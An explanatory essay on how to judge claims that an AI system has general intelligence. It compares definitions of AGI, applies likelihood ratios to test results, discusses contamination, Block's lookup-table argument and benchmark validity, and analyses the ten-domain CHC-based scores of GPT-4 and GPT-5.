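# What counts as evidence that an AI system has general intelligence

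## General intelligence and the rival definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that has general intelligence at roughly human level. General intelligence is the ability to perform well across many different kinds of mental task, including new ones. Most researchers would accept both definitions and still disagree about whether a particular system qualifies, because "many", "new" and "roughly" are imprecise. Someone who calls a system AGI might mean that it knows as much as an educated adult, that it picks up new skills as quickly as one, or that it could do most people's jobs. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

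People are debating the question in late 2026 because of what language models can do. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, and now usually images and actions too; today's chatbots and agents run on such models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the company's president said then that he personally believes it has reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage statement, and it helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Its scores are uneven, though. It reached 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. On tests closer to routine office work, it scored 72.6% for operating a computer and 41.4% for automating multi-step workflows,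 according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

### General intelligence in people

Psychologists studied general intelligence long before anyone applied the idea to machines. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, count this among the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. Psychologists summarise the pattern as a general factor, *g*, which is roughly the single number per person that best captures what the tests share.

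The size of the factor is well established. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) describe how John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, some by researchers who had said there was no general factor. Carroll found positive correlations in every study, and a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's scores. The rest came from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to a single test, and measurement error. If a large group takes two quite different sets of tests, the two resulting *g* scores correlate highly, so the factor doesn't depend much on which tests the psychologist picks.

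Nobody knows what causes the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Godfrey Thomson showed decades ago that they could arise without a general factor. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, and told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that general intelligence doesn't exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities and some abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Her objection counts against a single all-purpose mental mechanism but doesn't cast doubt on the correlations.

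The "general" in AGI also means something different from *g*. The factor describes how people in a population differ from one another. If everyone were equally able, *g* would disappear from the data, but each person could still hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a card game. When people call a machine generally intelligent, they usually mean that a single system can do a similarly wide range of things.

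The correlations do support inferring that someone who multiplies large numbers quickly in their head is probably better than average at other mental tests. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster but can do almost nothing else. Chess engines are similarly limited. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* that chess, though it takes a person much mental effort, comes down largely to brute-force search, which means checking enormous numbers of possible moves. Calculators and chess engines are narrow AI, or at least narrow computing, meaning they are very good at one task or a small family of tasks.

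*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied Spearman's method to language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation, more than double the human figure. Newer models tend to have more data and computing power behind them and to improve on everything at once. That alone could produce most of the pattern, so the result doesn't show that models have twice as much *g* as people. The sample is also small, and scores on two of the benchmarks, one for writing code and one for hard general knowledge, were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

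### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the first known use of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future weapons. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle.

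The term was later coined a second time, independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on how to build broadly capable machines, and thought the working title, "Real AI", too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg suggested the term in reply to an email asking for a better title. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. The book described AGI as having some self-understanding and control over itself, and as able to solve varied problems, including ones it did not know about when it was built.

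Goertzel liked that the name "AGI" echoed the *g* factor, but he had doubts about the word "general" because he thought every real system would be better at some problems than at others. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the name caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had drawn AI away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the name as a put-down of everyone else's work.

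### Four families of definition

**Breadth of human-level performance.** In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and assess this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide cognition into ten mental faculties and compare a system with a broad sample of adults on each. They assess only what the system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so.

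**Efficient learning of new skills.** François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He doesn't count skill itself as intelligence, because enough training can produce a high score on almost any known task. The distinction is visible in human ageing. Deary and colleagues note that vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady into old age, while reasoning about unfamiliar patterns declines from young or middle adulthood.

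**Achieving goals in many environments.** Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that didn't use humans as the standard. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and machines may differ from people and from each other by many orders of magnitude.

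**Outperforming people at most economically valuable work.** OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both broad competence at work and the autonomy to do it without constant direction. The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether the work includes physical labour. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans". Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI.

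### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company trains an AI office worker on records of nearly every job that people do at a computer, and it now does most of those jobs unsupervised and better than the typical employee. Suppose also that such jobs make up most of the economy's valuable work. The company froze the system after training, so it forgets each assignment when the assignment ends. When someone teaches it a card game with invented rules, it needs thousands of rounds to play as well as a person does after ten.

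| Definition | Is the office worker AGI? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most economically valuable work | Yes | It outperforms people at most such work, on its own |
| Breadth of human-level performance | No | It falls far below an ordinary adult at learning and long-term memory |
| Efficient learning of new skills | No | Its skills came from huge amounts of training, and new ones cost it far more practice than they cost a person |
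| Goals in many environments | Unclear | It does well if the environments resemble offices and badly if most of them are unfamiliar |

The four camps in this story agree on the facts about the system. More testing would not bring them together, because they define AGI differently. A different system could reverse their answers. For example, one that learned as fast as a bright twelve-year-old and knew about as much would do well by Chollet's standard but fail OpenAI's.

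The same thing happens with real systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definition. The claim held only where AGI was defined by task performance. It failed on psychological breadth and on learning efficiency, and it could not be judged on the economic definition because there was too little evidence about how much labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and some verdicts may have changed because models have improved a great deal since.

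Aguilera Briones also argues that capability evidence alone can't be expected to settle the disagreement, since each definition depends on a judgment about what is worth counting. That seems right for systems like the office worker, but it is less convincing for a system that comfortably passed all four standards, since there would be little left to argue about. The choice of definition matters most when a system is far ahead of people in some respects and behind them in others. Astra's mixed scores put it in this position.

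### What AGI does not have to include

People often attach further properties to AGI, and consciousness is probably the most common. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who use the term now are really wondering whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. In 1997, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Gubrud, did not require systems to be conscious as long as they could do the work. None of the four families requires consciousness either, since they all count things that an outside observer can measure. Some of the confusion comes from the older phrase "strong AI". The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, while philosophers follow John Searle in using it for the idea that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

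Autonomy is harder to separate because the definitions conflict on it. OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition. Under a breadth definition, a system that answered every question as well as an educated adult could qualify even if it acted only when asked. Autonomy without much intelligence is common, as in robot vacuum cleaners, and how far a capable system acts alone depends partly on what its owners permit. Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, and treat these tendencies as something to measure separately.

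Definitions of AGI used to include embodiment, meaning a body that acts in the physical world, but most no longer do. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and definitions then narrowed to what a person can do at a computer. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a more recent narrowing to the economically valuable part of those tasks. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived is therefore claiming less than Minsky predicted, unless they say otherwise.

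Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all mental tasks. It differs from AGI because how general a system is and how good it is are separate questions. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Some writers nonetheless equate AGI with superintelligence. For example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, introduces the two as the same thing. Under that definition, AGI requires a level of ability that no human has.

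"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The briefing notes that some people define AGI itself by its economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. But a system's effects may not reflect how general its abilities are. A system that only designed cheap new materials might transform industry while remaining as narrow as a chess engine, and a machine with the full range of human abilities might change very little if it cost more to run than the people it could replace.

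## What makes an observation evidence of general intelligence

Suppose people agree on a definition of AGI and want to know whether a system that passed a bar exam meets it. To judge how much the pass matters, they need to know how likely systems with and without general intelligence would each be to pass.

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. In general terms, it is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1, the observation is no evidence either way. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, then says:

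odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new system has general intelligence. A system with general intelligence would pass the bar exam 95% of the time. A system without it would pass 80% of the time, because it trained on the web, which is full of old exam questions. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A pass raises the odds that the system has general intelligence from 0.25 to about 0.30, which is a probability of about 23%.

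Now suppose the task is unlike anything published, and a general system would pass it 90% of the time and other systems 10% of the time. If the system passes, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 2.25 and the probability to about 69%.

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 20 have general intelligence. On the exam, 19 of those 20 pass, as do 64 of the other 80, so only 19 of the 83 systems that pass have general intelligence. On the new task, 18 of the 20 pass, as do 8 of the other 80, so 18 of the 26 that pass have general intelligence.

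| Result | Probability if general | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of general intelligence afterwards (20% before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the exam | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| Fails the exam | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Passes the new task | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| Fails the new task | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |

Passing the new task is much stronger evidence of general intelligence than passing the exam, even though a general system is slightly less likely to pass the new task. This is almost entirely because systems without general intelligence pass the new task much less often. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make the general point in *Phantom Evidence* that a genuine success is usually very likely to look convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often something that isn't genuine also looks convincing.

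Kamitani and Shirakawa note that successes with a shared cause can accumulate without the evidence growing in proportion. If exam passes were independent of each other, about 13 of them would provide as much evidence as one pass on the new task. But a system that passes the bar exam because it learned the material from the web will probably pass the medical exam for the same reason, so the second pass adds little.

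The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 2% would reach only about 16% after the pass on the new task, while someone who began at 60% would reach 93%. They could therefore disagree about whether the system has general intelligence even if they agreed on how strongly the test result supports it.

Nobody knows the two pass rates for real systems. No AI systems are universally accepted as generally intelligent, so the pass rate for generally intelligent systems has to come from human performance or from judgment. The rate for narrow systems is easier to estimate, because testers can give the same test to systems that everyone agrees are narrow. If a simple program that retrieves text also passes, the test can't distinguish the two kinds of system. Researchers have tried to estimate likelihood ratios for consciousness, which is at least as hard to define. *Initial results of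 the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combined many indicators and estimated a ratio of about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for the language models of 2024. The last figure is mild evidence against consciousness in those models.

### Necessary, sufficient and indicative signs

A sign is necessary if every system with general intelligence shows it, so its absence rules general intelligence out. A sign is sufficient if only a system with general intelligence could show it, so its presence proves general intelligence. Most signs are only indicative, meaning that they change the probability of general intelligence without proving it or ruling it out.

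The Turing test has been interpreted in all of these ways. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing thought that passing was sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains why it could not be necessary: an intelligent creature might live too differently from us to pass as human, or might refuse to pretend. The same article argues that Turing treated a pass as indicative when he predicted that average judges would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. How much such a result should raise confidence depends on the length and number of the sessions and the skill of the judges.

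A failed test is strong evidence against general intelligence only if a general system would probably have passed. In the table, failing the exam cuts the probability that the system is general from 20% to 6%, so this exam is much more informative when a system fails it than when it passes. If the exam were in a language the system had never encountered, a general system might pass 10% of the time and other systems 5%, and a failure would lower the probability only to about 19%.

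A system can also fail at something it is able to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this using a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows itself on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may likewise fail because of the format of the prompt or a limit on its answers. A model that can't reply in the required format may still show the ability in another way, for instance by assigning a higher probability to the correct ending of a sentence than to the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials that the model doesn't.

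If a model keeps failing after testers have reworded the question, relaxed the format and given it practice, the more likely explanation is that it lacks the ability. Similarly, a single correct answer doesn't show that a model can do the task dependably.

### Other reasons a system might pass

Anything that helps a system pass without general intelligence weakens the pass as evidence. The best-known example is contamination, where a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. If a leak raised the pass rate of systems without general intelligence on the new task from 10% to 80%, a pass would raise the probability that a system has general intelligence from 20% to only 22%. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare leaks to stocking a pond before a fishing contest, which makes a big catch weak evidence of the angler's skill.

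Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but not task-specific training. A developer can commission thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model gains a real skill, but one that may be as narrow as a chess engine's. Testers can check for this narrowness by changing the task in ways that would hardly trouble a person who understood it.

Human help can be difficult to spot. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but it was reacting to the questioner's unconscious movements. With AI systems, the help more often comes through the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. Giving every model a notepad is much like giving exam candidates paper, but a harness that breaks a particular kind of puzzle into easy steps contains some of the solution.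 The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles is partly about how much credit the harness deserves.

A pass is also weaker evidence if someone selected the test after seeing the results. Suppose a company runs ten new-task tests and announces only the best result. If the tests are independent, a system with a 10% chance of passing each one has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of passing at least one. A general system would almost certainly pass at least one. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 9 to about 1.5, and the announced pass raises the probability of general intelligence from 20% to only 28%. Passing a single test planned in advance would have raised it to 69%. Outsiders who don't know about the other nine tests will overrate the result. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) describes a similar problem with demonstrations. A judge who keeps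 to subjects she knows a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript that reveals nothing about the program's wider abilities.

The judges may be too easily impressed. People tend to read understanding into even simple conversational programs (the ELIZA effect), and experts can misjudge fluent text too. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. They point out that language models learn to produce text that people find plausible, and that further training on human ratings pushes them toward whatever raters like. Training therefore comes close to rewarding models for sounding intelligent. Having a second model grade the answers doesn't help unless it can check them against something independent, such as a proof checker or the result of an experiment.

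### Block's machine that answers from a table

The most extreme form of contamination would be a system that behaved intelligently in every respect just by looking up stored answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that such a system is possible and that it would not be intelligent.

People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. They store the list in a very simple machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence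 of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.

Block accepts that a machine with its own general methods of learning and problem-solving could be intelligent even if it didn't think like a person, as could Martians with quite different mental processes. The table is a special case because it does almost no processing.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Using rough figures for the number of meaningful sentences, he estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. His main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly. That view is a claim about what a word means, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

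If this argument is right, intelligent behaviour does not logically entail intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. Behaviour would be no evidence only if the table were a realistic explanation of how an actual system passed, and Shieber shows how unrealistic it is. By a generous estimate, the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table needs an entry for every possible conversation, and the number of possible conversations doubles with each further bit, so a table as big as the universe would run out after about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per letter, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, a judge free to ask about anything could expose the machine in under five minutes.

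As Shieber acknowledges, this rules out only pure memorisation. Block suggests a more practical cheat, which combines a modest store of conversations with some conversational tricks and is meant only to do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. A contaminated language model is closer to this mixture than to the giant table. It may have memorised some answers and worked out others, so testers need to know whether it could have memorised the answers to their particular questions.

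Some philosophers also reject Block's verdict on the table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that someone could produce the table by automatically converting a program that models a human mind. If the original program was intelligent, it isn't clear why the conversion would remove its intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. We can treat behaviour as evidence without settling either dispute. McDermott complains that many people have wrongly concluded from Block's argument that clever programmers can always fake intelligence and that passing a test therefore means nothing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has used the table in the current debate over whether AGI is already here.

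### Construct validity

Even an honest, uncontaminated pass can be evidence of something other than general intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality. Among other things, a valid test of general intelligence should cover all the important abilities, predict how a system will do on later tasks, and not mainly measure something else, such as general knowledge.

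An exam that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. A law graduate who passes the bar can almost certainly also follow a recipe and remember what happened yesterday, so the examiners don't need to check. Nobody can assume the same of an AI system. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that the long history of psychologists' test batteries shows that different testers can reproduce the procedure, but not that the tests measure the same property in a machine as in a person.

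Many AI benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, 32% included a comparison with people, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that models had seen the test material in training. About 21% required a special output format, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format rather than a lack of the ability being tested. Pairs of experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, and newer benchmarks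 may be better.

Evidence of generality depends on how the test questions were chosen. Shieber shows that a system able to handle fewer than half of all questions in some range would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of sensibly answering 75 out of 100 chosen at random, and the risk of error shrinks very fast as the sample grows. But the argument works only if the questions are a random sample of the whole range. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17% of benchmarks used random sampling, while 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. The difficulty is worse for general intelligence, because nobody has a list of all mental tasks from which to draw a sample.

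Reporting is often weak as well, with only 16% of the benchmarks including uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare AI models, argues that broad claims of superiority often rest on a single average score, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. By that standard, a claim of general intelligence needs especially strong evidence, because it is about as broad as a claim about a model can be.

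### Who chooses the test

In 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a framework called "definitional alignment" for assessing definitions of AGI before anyone weighs the evidence for an AGI claim. A definition has to be clear enough for an outsider to judge whether a system meets it. Aguilera Briones scores definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | Outperforming people on many tasks | Economically valuable work | Breadth of an educated adult | Efficient learning |
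| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operationalizability | A test that a system could clearly fail | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | A broad range of tasks fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions | Low | Partial | High | High |
| Autonomy | A clear statement of whether the system must act on its own | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reference standard | A precise standard, such as which people to compare the system with | Low | Partial | High | High |
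| Stability | A rule whose meaning stays comparable over time | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The framework has no total score, by design. It adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rules.

The first definition in the table does worst largely because the person making the claim often picks the tasks. A company can say that its system outperforms people without saying which people, and it can select the tasks after seeing the scores. The ten tests raised the same problem, but here the company can choose among definitions as well as results. Aguilera Briones rightly doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a claim is false, since an interested party can still run a good test. But outsiders have more reason to trust the result if the company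 fixed the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark beforehand, and if someone else did the scoring.

The scores are less secure than this argument, since they come from Aguilera Briones alone and no independent raters have checked them. A high score means only that outsiders could apply the definition consistently. A precise definition might still leave out something essential to general intelligence, and a vague one might be closer to what people care about.

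OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why the audit includes certification. According to Aguilera Briones, who cites public reports, the terms in force from 2019 initially let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI, even though the decision affected Microsoft's commercial rights. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They changed the terms again in April 2026, so that the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones.

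## Breadth across human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century cataloguing the mental abilities on which people differ. Since nobody has a list of all mental tasks, several researchers have proposed testing AI systems on the abilities in such a catalogue. A system with general intelligence should do reasonably well on all of them, and a narrow system should fail badly on at least one, so both passes and failures could be informative.

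### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* bases its list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines Carroll's analysis of test scores with work by the psychologists Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The theory has three layers: the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern, at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests moved toward this model in the late 1990s and 2000s.

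One standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and movement, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
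| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage; find the warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Draw a conclusion from several clues; work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
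| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order; answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts about a campaign Napoleon never fought | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally; trace a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
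| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute; draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework specifies kinds of task and gives examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can use the best tests available at the time and mark the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it also means two careful testers could give the same model different totals. The pass mark of 100 represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, and plenty of people with college degrees would probably fall short.

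### Where GPT-5 fell short

GPT-5's scores form a jagged profile, with very high peaks and surprising gaps. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. In visual processing, it got no points for reasoning about images or for scanning a complex scene. It also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. For speed, it scored only on reading, writing and arithmetic.

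Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott describe some of the evidence behind these scores in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). On one set of spatial reasoning problems, GPT-5 scored 71% and people averaged 89%. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of the pattern than when given the picture. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models could mostly do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the shapes.

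Long-term memory storage was the only domain in which both models scored zero. Their developers had frozen them after training, so they retained nothing from one session to the next. Engineers can partly work around this by feeding a model a long record of its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is expensive, fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context, and makes a system look more general than it is. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja nonetheless gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

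GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its score of 57 shouldn't be taken as the score of current systems. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reasoning score, at least, is probably out of date. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, although it used a harness specific to OpenAI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, about the model Anthropic released in November 2026, finds that the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. That is one experienced user's impression, and it doesn't show whether the model would score anything for memory storage.

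### What an average hides

A model with perfect scores in nine domains and no memory storage would get 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this would be misleading, because such a system would have a form of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the problem lies in the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati proposes using a whole family of averages, called power means:

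M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores. The lower p is, the less a high score in one domain can compensate for a low score in another. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores' product. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

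Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the last.

| Average | p | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 90^0.9 × 10^0.1 | about 72 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) | 50 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | The weakest domain | 10 |

A system that scored 82 in every domain would get 82 by all four methods. The effect of an improvement also depends on the method. Adding ten points to any one domain raises the arithmetic mean by one point. The harmonic mean rises from 50 to about 67 if those points go to the weak domain, but barely changes if they go to a strong one.

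Fourati applied this to an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which had an arithmetic mean of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16 depends heavily on how tiny that number is. If the minimum were one point out of 100, GPT-5's published scores would give a geometric mean of about 39.

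All of these averages give 100 only to a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice between them doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under this definition, only how close an imperfect system seems to be. But the word "general" suggests that weaknesses should count for more than they do in an arithmetic mean, because a system that couldn't reason about anything new wouldn't be general, however much it knew.

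But the strict averages give absurd results for some people. A blind adult would score zero for visual processing, so her geometric and harmonic means would both be zero, yet nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A good rule would be strict about essential abilities and lenient about the rest. None of these averages can do that while it treats all ten domains alike, and researchers disagree about which abilities are essential. For example, someone who counts learning as part of general intelligence will think a zero for memory storage is disqualifying, while someone interested only in what a system can already do may not.

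The weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. Equal weights make speed count as much as reasoning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a measure of generality from CHC theory, but it leaves memory and speed for a separate assessment, so a system with no long-term memory would not score lower on generality.

Overall scores also depend on where the boundaries between domains are drawn. Older versions of CHC theory treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on a single memory domain, and its average over nine domains would have been 61 instead of 57. Its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 54, with no change in what the model could do. The strict averages are harder to raise with a few strong scores, but they are much more sensitive to the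 choice of domains. The full profile is better evidence than any of these totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. It assesses both how capable and how general a system is, without giving a single total. Its levels are set by comparing a system's performance with percentiles of human performance. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have likewise proposed grading generality instead of sorting systems into "narrow" and "general". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd says *A Definition of AGI* builds on the 2023 framework by replacing a vague "wide range" of tasks with a list.

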